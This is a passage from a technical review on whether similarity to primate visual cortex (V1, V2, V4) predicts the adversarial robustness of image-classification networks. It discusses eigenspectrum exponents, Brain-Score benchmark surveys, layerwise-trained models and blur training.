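One explanation for the better match concerns how a population of neurons divides its activity between coarse and fine features of an image. Principal component analysis of the neurons' responses to many images finds the direction in which the population's activity varies most, then the direction with the next most variation, and so on. The list of variances along these directions is called the eigenspectrum. In visual cortex it roughly follows a power law, in which the variance of the $n$th component is proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$. The larger the exponent $\alpha$, the more the variation is concentrated in the first few components. Early components tend to carry coarse features of the image and late ones fine features.

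The theory comes from *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (2019). Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues recorded about 10,000 V1 neurons in awake mice and found an exponent close to 1. They also proved that if the variance fell off more slowly, the population's response could not be smooth. Tiny changes to the image could then cause large changes in activity, as adversarial perturbations do in networks.

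A simplified case shows where the threshold comes from. Tatsukawa and Teramae (2025), in *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information*, consider neurons that respond to a single angle $\theta$, such as the tilt of a line. The $n$th pair of components follows $n^{-\alpha/2}\cos n\theta$ and $n^{-\alpha/2}\sin n\theta$, so its variance falls off as $n^{-\alpha}$. The late components also oscillate faster as the angle changes. The squared change in the whole population, per squared unit of change in $\theta$, is

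$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} n^{\,2-\alpha}$$

If $\alpha$ is 2, every term equals 1, so the sum is 10 for 10 pairs of components and 10,000 for 10,000 pairs. If $\alpha$ is 4, the sum never exceeds 1.65, however many pairs there are. For a single angle, the sum stays bounded only if $\alpha$ is greater than 3. For a stimulus that can vary in $d$ independent ways, the threshold is $1+2/d$, which is just above 1 for natural images because they vary in so many ways.

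The theorem applies to an infinitely large population. Any real network has a finite number of units and a finite sensitivity, so an exponent below 1 suggests fragility without proving it.

Kong and colleagues estimated an exponent of at least 1 for the macaque neurons, but cautioned that 166 neurons may be too few for a stable value. They fed each network 2,816 ImageNet photographs and computed exponents layer by layer. In both matched pairs, the adversarially trained network had the higher exponent across its layers, which agrees with the theory. But the increase was slight, and the exponents of the adversarially trained networks were well below 1.

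Across all 40 networks, robust accuracy correlated only weakly with the exponent (R = 0.362, p = 0.022), which accounted for 13% of the variation. With ridge regression, the correlation dropped to 0.159 (p = 0.327). The regression method mattered because each network's exponent came from the layer that best predicted V1, and a different regression can pick a different layer. Robust training seems to raise the exponent within an architecture, but architectures differ so much even without it that the exponent poorly predicts which networks are robust.

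Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020), in *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, controlled the exponent directly with a training penalty that pulled the eigenspectrum's exponent towards 1. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, a network with one hidden layer of 2,000 units then resisted both PGD and a simpler one-step attack much better, without training on adversarial images. The penalty spread this network's variance over more components than ordinary training did, whereas in Kong and colleagues' pairs the robust network's variance lay in slightly fewer. Both studies link robustness to an exponent near 1, but their networks approached it from opposite sides.

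Gerum, Pirlot and colleagues (2022), in *Different Spectral Representations in Optimized Artificial Neural Networks and Brains*, tested a range of target exponents. In fully connected networks on MNIST, exponents of 2 to 3 gave more robustness than 1. In a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, robustness peaked at around 3, while clean accuracy was best at low exponents. These results count against the idea that a network becomes robust by copying V1's particular value, but they are consistent with the smoothness theorem, which sets only a minimum. *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* (2025) likewise links a slowly falling spectrum to weak robustness, without giving a special role to an exponent of 1. Nassar and Gerum both used very small networks, so their results may not carry over to ImageNet.

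V1's exponent is also less certain than it looked in 2022. Kong and colleagues estimated it with Stringer and colleagues' cross-validated PCA, which finds the components from one half of the repeated showings and measures their variance with the other half, so that random noise cancels out. Pospisil and Pillow (2024), in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, simulated recordings with a known exponent and found that the method underestimated it. Their reanalysis of the mouse data, published in a journal in revised form in 2025, gives a "broken" power law, shallow for the first components and about 20% steeper than an exponent of 1 for the later ones. If the same bias affects the macaque data, V1 is even further from the networks than Kong and colleagues calculated.

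The V1 exponent also varies between datasets. *Universality in mouse and human visual cortex* (Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner, 2024) reports 1.19 in mice and 1.85 in people. The human figure comes from functional MRI, in which each measurement pools many neurons, so some of the difference may come from the method.

Tatsukawa and Teramae calculated how accurately an ideal decoder could recover the stimulus from noisy responses, and found that accuracy does not get any worse below the critical exponent. The late components become extremely sensitive, but the decoder can still recover the information from the early ones. Their noise is random, whereas an attacker picks the most damaging change, so the proof does not show that low-exponent networks are safe from attack. It does imply that fragility depends on which components the readout uses as well as on the spectrum. They explain the brain's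 exponent by energy use, since a smaller exponent requires more neural activity and provides no more information.

It isn't clear that a higher exponent improves the match to cortex either. Townley and Bonner (2024), in *Investigating power laws in neural network models of visual cortex*, found that convolutional networks with lower exponents were better models of visual cortex, which is the reverse of what Kong and colleagues' pairs suggest. The exponent also depends on how it is calculated. When Townley and Bonner compared only the channels of a layer (one per filter), it never fell below 1, but when they included every position in the image, it could be much lower. A network may therefore appear to fall short of the theoretical minimum partly because of how the researcher counts its units.

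### Fine detail

If much of a network's variance is in late components, many of its units should respond to fine detail. Kong and colleagues tested this with the striped Gabor patches. They treated each network's input as 6.4 degrees wide, so the finest patch, at 56 cycles per image, had 8.75 cycles per degree. They compared the networks with data from a 1982 study of macaque V1, in which only 4 of 101 cells preferred frequencies in the highest band, 8 cycles per degree and up. A large proportion of the networks' units preferred the finest patch. Adversarially trained networks had fewer of these units and more that preferred around 3 cycles per degree, but they still had far more fine-detail units than the macaque.

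Adversarial training raised the similarity score, which has a maximum of 1 for identical distributions, from 0.763 to 0.817 for ResNet-50 and from 0.771 to 0.790 for ResNet-18. The score varied by 0.03 to 0.04 between random samples of 150 units, so the ResNet-18 increase is small by comparison. Across the 40 networks, the score correlated with robust accuracy at R = 0.544 and with V1 predictivity at R = 0.663.

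These correlations make frequency preference a plausible link between robust accuracy and V1 predictivity, but it can't fully explain their association. Those two measures have a correlation of 0.772, and the three correlations together give a partial correlation of about 0.65 after adjusting for frequency score. Most of the association is therefore unrelated to frequency preference, at least as this score measures it.

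*Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023) measured which frequencies of added noise disrupt a network's recognition. It found that the centre and width of this frequency band, together with the network's peak sensitivity within it, explained 66% of the variance in robust accuracy across adversarially trained networks.

Testing whether frequency preference causes robustness requires changing the preference and then attacking the network, as Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) did in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*. They began with networks trained to bring one layer closer to human brain activity, and those guided by higher areas were more robust than those guided by V1. To see which frequencies each network relied on, they broke down successful adversarial perturbations by frequency, reasoning that an attack of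 limited size concentrates where the network is most sensitive. The gain in robustness was larger in networks that relied less on the finest detail, from 56 to 112 cycles per image (rank correlation −0.81). It was also larger in those that relied more on very coarse detail, below 3.5 cycles (0.87), and on a middle band from 28 to 56 cycles that people need to recognise objects (0.98).

The team also imposed the same frequency preferences without brain data, by replacing 30% or 50% of the training images with versions that kept the structure in one frequency band and scrambled it elsewhere. Training towards coarse detail shifted the networks' frequency reliance much further than brain guidance had, but made them only modestly more robust. Training towards the middle band did not make them more robust, and sometimes made them easier to attack. Neither made the networks' activity much more like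 that of the human brain. Although frequency preference had correlated almost perfectly with robustness (0.98), these results indicate that it was not the cause.

### Three causal readings

The association between V1 predictivity and robust accuracy could arise in at least three ways, and more than one may be at work.

One explanation is that V1-likeness makes networks robust, as Kong and colleagues suggest when they propose building more V1-like models to improve robustness. The best support comes from studies that make a network more V1-like without adversarial training. *Monkey upload* describes an early example, in which a ResNet-18 learned to classify CIFAR-10 images while a second loss pulled the similarity matrix of its V1-like layer towards that of mouse V1. The mouse responses came from a model fitted to recordings. The second loss made the network more resistant to both random noise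 and adversarial attacks. The noiseless VOneNets count against this explanation, and so does VGG-19, a standard network that matched V1 as well as an adversarially trained network did.

The matched pairs are direct evidence that robust training makes networks V1-like, although the V1 match stops improving past a training budget of 0.5. Kong and colleagues also conclude that V1 may have acquired its exponent and preferred frequencies because these protect it from small disturbances. This goes beyond the evidence from the pairs, which shows only that one kind of pressure makes a network more V1-like. Other pressures might do the same. Tatsukawa and Teramae, for example, derive V1's exponent from an energy argument that involves no attacker.

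**A third property may produce both the V1 match and the robustness.** Adversarial training would then be one of several ways to give a network that property, and the other ways should also raise both scores. The leading candidate is reduced sensitivity to fine detail. Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information* that it partly explains why networks trained to resemble the brain are more robust. It would also fit the finding that networks trained on blurred images can match V1 well. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) reports that a network trained layer by layer predicted V1 about as well as an adversarially trained one. These results support the explanation for V1, since they show that other kinds of training can also produce the match. The evidence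 for robustness is weaker, because the low-frequency training of Shao and colleagues greatly changed which frequencies networks relied on but only slightly changed their robustness. If a third property does produce both scores, it must include something besides a preference for coarse detail.

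## 144 networks scored on 105 Brain-Score benchmarks

The 2020 and 2022 studies each compared a few dozen convolutional networks with a single visual area, V1. Hoak and colleagues took 144 networks of many kinds from Brain-Score, attacked them with AutoAttack, and compared their robust accuracy with their scores on every benchmark the platform offers. The averaged neural score predicted robust accuracy far less well than V1 explained variance had in 2020. The survey changed the networks, the neural score and the attack, so any of these could have contributed to the drop.

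### How 434 networks became 144

Brain-Score held scores for 434 networks, but only 240 were available to download, because researchers had submitted the others privately or the platform had retired them. Hoak and colleagues removed 89 of the 240. Some of the 89 took video as input or did not sort images into the 1,000 ImageNet categories. Others would not run on RobustBench, which the paper attributes to gradient masking. From the remaining 151, the researchers dropped the seven VOne networks, which AutoAttack could not handle, leaving 144.

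These figures come from the version presented at a workshop in October 2025. The first version, which Hoak and colleagues released in February 2025, had 118 networks and 106 benchmarks. They later dropped one benchmark that gave no valid score for any network. The two versions disagree in places, which helps show how much the results depend on which networks are included.

Most of the 144 networks are convolutional. The rest include vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches and let each patch draw on information from all the others, and hybrids of the two designs. A few had adversarial training, and a few had training meant to make them rely on shape rather than texture. Some of the networks are closely related. Of the 118 names listed in the first version, nine are numbered variants of one network, ReAlnet, and six are ResNets of different sizes from one project. Seven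 names contain "robust" or "AT", which suggests adversarial training. That would be about 6% of the list, compared with 10% in the 2020 study and 35% in the 2022 study.

The attack was AutoAttack with $L_\infty$ budgets of 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255, applied to ImageNet validation photographs. The largest budget is a quarter of the 4/255 that ImageNet leaderboards normally use.

According to the labels on the paper's heatmap, 37 of the 105 benchmarks are neural, 43 are behavioural and 25 are engineering. Of the neural benchmarks, 24 are for V1, but only one of those measures V1 predictivity the way the 2020 study did.

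### The averaged scores

Hoak and colleagues averaged each network's scores within each of the three groups, then fitted a straight line for each group to predict robust accuracy from the average. The table gives the $R^2$ of each fit, with its p-value in brackets.

| Averaged score | Budget 0.25/255 | Budget 0.5/255 | Budget 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | 0.094 (0.0008) | 0.040 (0.03) | 0.029 (0.07) |
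| Behavioural | 0.057 (0.009) | 0.002 (0.66) | 0.000 (0.88) |
| Engineering | 0.194 (<0.0001) | 0.074 (0.003) | 0.023 (0.10) |

Even the best neural result, with an $R^2$ of 0.094, is of little practical use. Knowing a network's neural score reduces the typical error in predicting its robust accuracy by about 5%, whereas the 2020 correlation would have reduced it by nearly half. At the largest budget, none of the three averages is significant at the usual p = 0.05 threshold.

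Engineering scores predict adversarial robustness best, probably because they include accuracy on ImageNet and on distorted photographs. A network that gets 40% of clean images right cannot get more than 40% right under attack, so when the attack budget is tiny, robust accuracy partly reflects clean accuracy. Stronger attacks push most standard networks' accuracy close to zero, whatever their clean accuracy, so the association fades.

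The p-values don't match a sample of 144 networks. An $R^2$ of 0.029 over 144 networks would give p = 0.04, but the reported value is 0.07. Based on the published numbers, the neural fits seem to use about 116 networks and the other two fits about 120. Missing scores may explain the difference, since Ahlert and colleagues found in 2024 that only 88 of the 241 networks then on Brain-Score had every neural and behavioural score. Missing scores could also distort a network's average, for instance if they were counted as zero.

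In the February version, which had fewer networks, the best $R^2$ values were higher: 0.13 for neural scores, 0.071 for behavioural and 0.27 for engineering. The neural association was also significant at all three budgets. Once the pool grew to 144 networks, the best value in each group fell by between a fifth and a third. *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, is one of the later papers that rely on the February version. It cites that version for the claim that more human-aligned models tend to be more robust, with the caveat that the relationship depends on how one measures alignment.

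### Are single benchmarks "strong predictors"?

Hoak and colleagues suspected that averaging hid the useful benchmarks, so they also correlated each of the 105 with robust accuracy at each budget. In their abstract, they call some benchmarks "strong predictors of adversarial robustness".

Among the neural benchmarks, those for V4 and IT had the strongest positive correlations at the two smaller budgets. A V2 benchmark, which fits a readout to the responses of macaque V2 neurons to naturalistic textures, had the strongest correlation at 1/255. The paper concludes that processing texture as the brain does, particularly beyond V1, helps make a network robust. But every image in that benchmark is of the same general kind, so we can't tell from this result whether a good match to V2 matters or only a good match on textures. V2 scores are also much lower than scores for the other areas. Ahlert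 and colleagues suggest this reflects either a lack of progress in modelling V2 or a badly calibrated benchmark.

Among the neural benchmarks, the most negative correlations mostly came from functional MRI. Networks that better matched human brain scans tended to be slightly easier to attack. The four benchmarks labelled as fMRI, one for each area from V1 to IT, all compare similarity matrices, while the main electrode benchmarks for the same areas fit a readout to monkey neurons. The two groups differ in species, recording method and scoring method, so the survey doesn't show which difference reverses the sign. Scores on two benchmarks of the same visual area can therefore correlate with robustness in opposite directions.

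Two sets of behavioural benchmarks correlated positively with robust accuracy at the smallest attack budget. Both use objects whose shape has been disrupted, such as a silhouette broken into pieces. People find these objects much harder to recognise, while many networks are barely affected, so a network scores well if it has the same difficulty as people. The correlation suggests that networks that depend on an object's overall shape are somewhat harder to attack. For most other behavioural benchmarks, the correlation fell as the attack grew stronger, often below zero.

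The engineering benchmarks that held up best at 1/255 test shape bias. They use pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin, and a network scores higher for answering "cat". The February version describes the best benchmarks as measuring a preference for texture over shape, which is backwards for these tests, and the workshop version corrects it. Engineering benchmarks don't count towards brain-likeness, so their success is little evidence about whether brain-likeness predicts robustness.

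None of these correlations looks strong in absolute terms. The paper shows them as coloured cells on a scale that ends at ±0.4, though some cells may exceed 0.4 if the scale cuts off larger values. A correlation of 0.4 accounts for 16% of the variance and would reduce prediction error by about 8%. At the smallest budget, the averaged engineering score already reaches a Pearson correlation of 0.44 ($\sqrt{0.194}$), so it isn't clear that any single benchmark does much better than the best average. At 1/255, where the averages explain almost nothing, the best single benchmarks do better.

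The 105 benchmarks at three budgets give 315 correlations. If no benchmark had any real relation to robustness, about 16 of these would still reach p < 0.05 by chance. With 144 independent networks, a correlation of only 0.16 is enough to reach that threshold. At any one budget, the highest correlation among 105 unrelated benchmarks would typically be about 0.23.

The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Ahlert and colleagues used it when they compared benchmarks with one another, requiring p < 0.0009 instead of 0.05. For 315 tests the threshold is 0.00016, which requires a correlation of about 0.31. Cells near the ends of the colour scale would pass, so the strongest associations are probably real. Correlations around 0.2 can't be distinguished from chance. The required correlation is actually higher than 0.31 because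 many of the networks are related.

The pattern isn't very stable, judging by a rough comparison of the February and workshop versions. In February, the neural benchmarks had steadier and more positive correlations as the budget rose, while the engineering benchmarks varied widely from task to task. The workshop version reports the reverse. Between the two versions, the team added 26 networks and switched from Pearson's correlation to Spearman's, which compares the networks' rank order and ignores how far apart their scores are.

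### Why 0.85 became 0.31

The best neural result in the survey is about $r = 0.31$, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.13 to 0.46 across 116 networks. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between this and the 0.85 that Dapello and colleagues reported. The 2020 figure for standard networks only was 0.73, and its interval began at 0.48.

Attack strength isn't the explanation, since the survey's smallest budget, 0.25/255, equals the 1/1020 used in 2020. The choice of attack probably contributes little. For networks without noise, AutoAttack usually lowers accuracy only a few points more than PGD, which is too little to reorder networks that differ by tens of points. The 2020 robustness score may also be a little less noisy because it averaged over three norms, while the survey used only $L_\infty$.

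Averaging the neural scores could do far more damage. Suppose that only one benchmark, V1 predictivity, is linked to robustness, with a correlation of $r_0$, and that the neural average mixes it with other benchmarks that relate to robustness only through their correlation with V1 predictivity. If there are $k$ benchmarks with equal spread, and every pair of them has correlation $c$, the average correlates with robustness at

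$$r = r_0\sqrt{\frac{1+(k-1)\,c}{k}}$$

Ahlert and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.2 between Brain-Score metrics. If all 37 benchmarks correlate with each other at that level, each correlates with their average at 0.47. If only one benchmark carries the association with robustness, averaging would then reduce a correlation of 0.85 to 0.40 and one of 0.73 to 0.34. If the average instead gives each of the four brain areas equal weight, as Brain-Score's own neural score does, and one area carries the whole association, 0.73 becomes 0.46. Averaging could therefore cause most of the drop even if V1 predictivity still predicted robustness as well as before.

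The heatmap suggests that something other than averaging weakened the link. V1 predictivity has its own cells there, and a correlation of 0.73 or 0.85 would put it far ahead of the other benchmarks. The February version does list V1 and V2 predictivity as strong positives. In the workshop version, however, the V4 and IT benchmarks lead at the smaller budgets and V2 at the largest, and V1 predictivity isn't mentioned among the strongest. Its absence is notable because the V1 benchmark appears to use the same recordings of responses to textures and noise as the 2020 study.

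One possible explanation is the switch to rank correlation. If adversarially trained networks are a small group that scores far above the others on both measures, they raise Pearson's $r$ a lot, but in a ranking they just take the top few places. In the two-group case from the previous section, with no relation inside either group, Pearson's $r$ is about 0.47 if 6% of the pool is robustly trained and the gap is four standard deviations on both scores. Spearman's is about $3p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of robustly trained networks, which gives 0.17. An association that depends on a few networks would therefore look moderate in February and weak in October, which is roughly what happened to V1 predictivity.

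This can't explain the 0.73 correlation among the 27 standard networks of 2020. That correlation may not extend beyond those networks, which were all convolutional. The properties that make one vision transformer match V1 better than another may be unrelated to those that separated AlexNet from ResNet.

Differences in clean accuracy may also hide the link. The survey and the 2020 correlation of 0.85 both used raw accuracy under attack, so using raw rather than normalised accuracy doesn't by itself explain why the results differ. But the choice matters more in the survey, where several network names suggest training on a small fraction of ImageNet. Such a network would classify poorly with or without an attack, while its early layers might still predict V1 reasonably well, which would blur any trend. Dividing by clean accuracy strengthened the 2020 correlation and could strengthen the survey's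 by more.

*Brain-like representational straightening of natural movies in robust feedforward neural networks* (2023) independently supports part of the V1 result, using Brain-Score's own tools. It reports that adversarially trained networks and networks trained on images with random noise both explained more V1 variance than non-robust ones. Resistance to random noise was enough to raise V1 explained variance, which suggests that V1 scores may not track adversarial robustness itself. The study also measured how straight a path each layer's activity follows as a natural movie plays. Across the layers of all its networks, straightness predicted V1 explained variance better than the network's robustness did.

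The V1 correlation for the survey's networks would be easy to calculate, since Brain-Score publishes the scores and Hoak and colleagues have released their code. To be informative, the calculation would need to use V1 predictivity alone, divide robust accuracy by clean accuracy, and leave out the adversarially trained networks. A correlation near 0.73 would mean that the survey's weak result came from averaging the benchmarks and using raw robust accuracy, while one near zero would mean that the 2020 trend among standard networks was specific to the 27 convolutional networks tested.

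### Robust networks cluster together

Hoak and colleagues also compared the networks' full sets of benchmark scores. They treated each network's scores as a point in a many-dimensional space and plotted the points with t-SNE, a method that draws them on a flat map while trying to keep neighbours together. They coloured each point by robust accuracy at the smallest budget. The robust networks formed one tight cluster, separate from the rest. The fragile ones were mostly scattered, except for a group in one corner.

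The paper concludes from this that "specific alignment will lead to robustness", and that designers could therefore optimise for the right benchmarks. The map supports only the weaker claim that robust networks tend to share a profile, which doesn't show that optimising for the profile would make a network robust. If most of the robust networks became robust through adversarial training, the shared profile could be a by-product of that training. The noiseless VOneNets, which have a high V1 score but little robustness, also count against the paper's claim, though the V1 score is only one part of a profile.

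Distances on a t-SNE map are unreliable, so a cluster that looks tight and isolated may not be tight or isolated in the original space. The profile also includes engineering benchmarks, such as accuracy on noisy or blurred photographs, which already test a form of robustness. Networks that share an architecture and a training recipe would appear close together on the map regardless of their robustness.

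Separate evidence suggests that adversarial training makes ImageNet networks more alike. In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) compared networks trained against $L_2$ perturbations of 0 (ordinary training), 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 3. As the perturbation size used in training rose, activity in the last layer before the classifier grew more similar across architectures on four similarity measures. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-category subset of ImageNet, this trend mostly disappeared for ordinary images, so convergence depends on the training data as well as on robustness.

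The networks' predictions did not converge along with their activity. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, pairs of highly robust networks chose the same label less often than pairs of standard networks. Klabunde and colleagues traced the disagreement to the final classification layer, and retraining that layer brought the predictions closer together. This would fit the survey's finding that the behavioural average had no detectable relation to robust accuracy at the two larger budgets. Neural benchmarks score a network's internal activity and behavioural benchmarks score its predictions, so if robust training aligns activity more than predictions, it should have a clearer effect on the neural scores.

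Robust networks also give answers that people don't. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional and two transformers. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, sixteen times the survey's smallest budget, these networks still classify 42% to 62% of images correctly. The team used an image generator and an evolutionary search to produce 1,008 pictures for which two of the networks confidently chose different labels, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each picture.

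Each classifier matched the human choice between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on pictures designed to make it disagree with another network. The majority vote of other participants matched it 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The networks' chance-level scores are weaker evidence against them than they seem, because the design nearly guarantees them. Exactly one of the two networks agrees with the participant on every picture, so the four networks must average about 50%. The experiment could have shown that one network was consistently closer to people than the others, but none was.

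A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. They matched individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants matched one another 81.3% of the time. The pictures were still chosen because they confuse robust networks, so the gap on ordinary photographs could be smaller. But Reznik and colleagues show that networks can withstand attacks far stronger than any in the survey and still draw the boundaries between categories in different places from people. Robust networks could therefore share a profile and all still differ from human vision in ways the benchmarks barely detect.

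## Networks that match V1 and V2 without adversarial training

Training each layer separately or mixing blurred photographs into the training set can also produce high V1 or V2 scores, so a high score does not by itself show that a network is robust. The blur-trained networks were slightly harder to attack. The studies of layerwise training report no adversarial attacks, so we can't tell from them whether the networks that best match early visual cortex are robust.

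### Training each layer separately

Ordinary training adjusts every layer to reduce a single error at the network's output, and a large network can do this with many kinds of early layer. In *Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2* (2024), Parthasarathy, Hénaff and Simoncelli suspected that this is why standard networks model V1 and V2 poorly. They found that higher ImageNet accuracy among the networks on Brain-Score went with a better match to IT but not to V1 or V2.

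They therefore gave each layer its own training goal. Their network, LCL-V2, consists of the first two convolutional layers of AlexNet, a small network from 2012. For the first layer, they cut patches 48 pixels wide from photographs and made two versions of each, which differed slightly in position, size, brightness and contrast. They also added random noise to one of the two. Let $c_{ij}$ be the correlation, over a batch of patches, between output $i$ for one version and output $j$ for the other. (The outputs come from a small helper network that sits on top of the layer during training.) The layer learns to minimise

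$$\sum_i (1-c_{ii})^2 + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{j\neq i} c_{ij}^2$$

The first sum is zero when every output responds in the same way to both versions. The second is zero when different outputs are uncorrelated, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The second layer is trained with the same objective, but with patches twice as wide and larger distortions, because each of its units covers a larger part of the image. No error signal passes from the second layer back to the first, and the training uses no labels or attacks.

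The team tested the result on 103 macaque V2 neurons, with the same 450 texture and noise images used for the V1 recordings in the 2020 study. The table gives the noise-corrected explained variance, from the appendix to Parthasarathy and colleagues' paper.

| Network | Training | V2 explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, first two layers (LCL-V2) | Layerwise, no attacks | 0.417 |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial ($L_2$, 3) | 0.402 |
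| AlexNet | Adversarial ($L_2$, 3) | 0.397 |
| AlexNet | Standard | 0.353 |
| ResNet-50 | Standard | 0.320 |

Adversarial training raised the V2 score by 0.044 for AlexNet and by 0.082 for ResNet-50, so the effect that Kong and colleagues found in V1 extends to V2. Layerwise training raised AlexNet's score by 0.064 without adversarial examples. The layerwise-trained network's lead over the adversarially trained networks is small given that scores vary by 0.007 or 0.008 between cross-validation splits. On V1, the first layer of LCL-V2 scored about as well as the adversarially trained AlexNet, and two to four percentage points better than networks without robust training.

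The V2 score overstates how much adversarial training improves the match to V2 in particular, because some V2 neurons behave much like V1 neurons. Parthasarathy and colleagues sorted the 103 neurons by how well a steerable pyramid predicted them. This hand-built V1 model is a fixed set of filters for edges of several sizes and angles, and it alone explained nearly 30% of the variance in V2. Most of the adversarially trained AlexNet's advantage came from the quarter of neurons that the pyramid predicted best. On the quarter that it predicted worst, every network scored much lower, and LCL-V2 led the adversarially trained AlexNet by about five points.

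A second test looked at a property that V2 has and V1 lacks. V2 neurons tend to respond more strongly to a texture than to noise with the same mix of spatial frequencies. For a neuron that gives response $t$ to the texture and $n$ to the noise, the size of this preference is

$$R = \frac{t-n}{t+n}$$

A neuron that fires 30 spikes per second for bark and 20 for the matching noise has an $R$ of 0.2. The team ranked 15 texture families by their average $R$, once for the real neurons and once for each network's predictions. The rank correlation with the real neurons was 0.90 for LCL-V2, compared with 0.56 for the adversarially trained AlexNet and 0.58 for the standard one. With just 15 families, these differences barely pass the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (p = 0.040 and 0.047).

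Adversarial training therefore raised AlexNet's V2 score without making its texture preferences more like V2's. This counts against Hoak and colleagues' suggestion that brain-like texture processing helps make a network robust. They based that suggestion on a V2 benchmark apparently built on these same recordings.

### V4 and the baseline of random weights

Yerxa, Chung and Simoncelli (2026), in *Modeling Visual Cortex by Maximizing Layer-wise Multiscale Manifold Capacity*, extended layerwise training to three stages, meant to model V1, V2 and V4. They turned each photograph into an artificial video of eight frames by sliding and resizing a cropping window. A stage's response to each frame is a list of numbers, which they scaled to length 1. The average over frames is the video's centroid. The centroids of all the videos in a batch form the columns of a matrix $C$, and each stage learns to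 minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = -\|C\|_*$$

Here $\|C\|_*$ is the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. It is large when the centroids are long and point in different directions. Suppose there are two videos and a stage responds identically to every frame within each one, so both centroids have length 1. The norm is then 2 if the centroids are at right angles and about 1.41 if they coincide. If the responses vary so much from frame to frame that each centroid shrinks to length 0.5, the norm is only 1 even when the centroids are at right angles. The norm is therefore largest when a stage responds alike to all the frames of one video and differently to different videos. The first stage averages over two frames, the second over four and the third over all eight, so later stages have to tolerate larger changes.

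Yerxa and colleagues compared this network with several baselines on the same 102 V1 and 103 V2 neurons as before, and on 211 V4 neurons that responded to photographs and to textures made from them. In all three areas, the layerwise network predicted the neurons' responses better than a standard AlexNet and about as well as an AlexNet trained against $L_2$ perturbations. Yerxa and colleagues claim in their introduction that it also outperformed the adversarially trained network, but they describe the two as similar in their results section. The adversarially trained AlexNet is a strong baseline in V2, where it ranks third of 450 networks on Brain-Score's leaderboard for this dataset.

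The baselines suggest that a V1 score is a weak test of what a network has learned. An AlexNet with random weights, which can't classify anything, predicted V1 only modestly worse than a trained standard AlexNet. The hand-built steerable pyramid predicted V1 substantially better than any of the trained networks. Much of a standard network's V1 score seems to come from the thousands of units available to the readout. When Yerxa and colleagues restricted the readout to a few units per neuron, the random network fell well behind and needed hundreds of units to narrow the gap.

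Hand-built filters give the best V1 scores without any training, but their robust accuracy can't be measured without a classifier. The noiseless VOneNet, which adds trained layers after such filters, was only slightly more robust than an ordinary ResNet-50.

### The missing attacks

Neither layerwise study reports an adversarial attack. Both froze the early layers, trained ordinary AlexNet layers on top to classify ImageNet, and measured accuracy on 17 sets of altered pictures, such as sketches, silhouettes and noisy photographs. With these added layers, LCL-V2 scored 49.2%, compared with 44.3% for a standard AlexNet and 39.1% for the adversarially trained one. Yerxa and colleagues' best version scored 48.5%.

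These scores are not a substitute for robust accuracy. The only adversarially trained network among them, an AlexNet, came last on the altered pictures. A network that recognises sketches well might still fail under a perturbation of a quarter of a colour level.

The decisive experiment would be to attack the layerwise network, the adversarially trained AlexNet and the standard AlexNet at the same budgets. They share nearly the same architecture, and the layerwise and adversarially trained networks match V1 about equally well. If the layerwise network lost accuracy as quickly as the standard one, then a network could clearly score high on V1 and V2 without being robust. If it kept about as much accuracy as the adversarially trained one, that would be the best evidence so far that matching early cortex protects a network. The experiment would take little work, because Parthasarathy and colleagues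 have published their trained network.

A good result for the layerwise network would still need careful interpretation, because both teams trained with random noise. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.1, or roughly 10 to 25 colour levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. LCL-V2 was trained on two versions of each patch, only one of them noisy, so it learned to respond as if the noise were absent. The 2023 study of natural movies found that training on noisy images was enough to raise V1 explained variance. Both layerwise studies kept the noise while varying other parts of training, so some of the V1 match may come from this mild form of robustness training.

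### Training on blurred photographs

Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur in convolutional neural networks*, did attack their networks. They started from the observation that much of what people see is blurry, because the eye resolves fine detail only near the centre of gaze, whereas the photographs in ImageNet are nearly all sharp. They trained eight convolutional architectures, from AlexNet to ResNet-101, in three ways:

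- on sharp images only;
- with weak blur, where 69.4% of images were sharp and most of the rest only slightly blurred;
- with strong blur, where an image was equally likely to be sharp or to have a Gaussian blur of 1, 2, 4 or 8 pixels.

Paired t-tests compared blur-trained networks with networks of the same architecture trained on sharp images, across eight architectures. On Brain-Score's macaque recordings, strong blur improved the prediction of V1 (t(7) = 3.97, p = 0.005) and V2 (t(7) = 5.35, p = 0.001), while V4 and IT scores stayed about the same. The V1 gain averaged 1.4 times its standard deviation across architectures, so it was fairly consistent, but its absolute size can't be determined from the t-value. Weak blur also improved V2 (t(7) = 2.97, p = 0.02). On the recordings by Cadena and colleagues, both kinds of blur improved V1.

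Blur training also made the networks somewhat harder to attack. Jang and Tong used PGD with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.001, almost the same as the 1/1020 used in the 2020 and 2022 studies. Networks trained with strong blur averaged 19.63% accuracy, compared with 13.61% for those trained on sharp images. With an $L_2$ budget of 1, the averages were 12.04% for strong blur, 7.14% for weak blur and 4.47% for sharp images.

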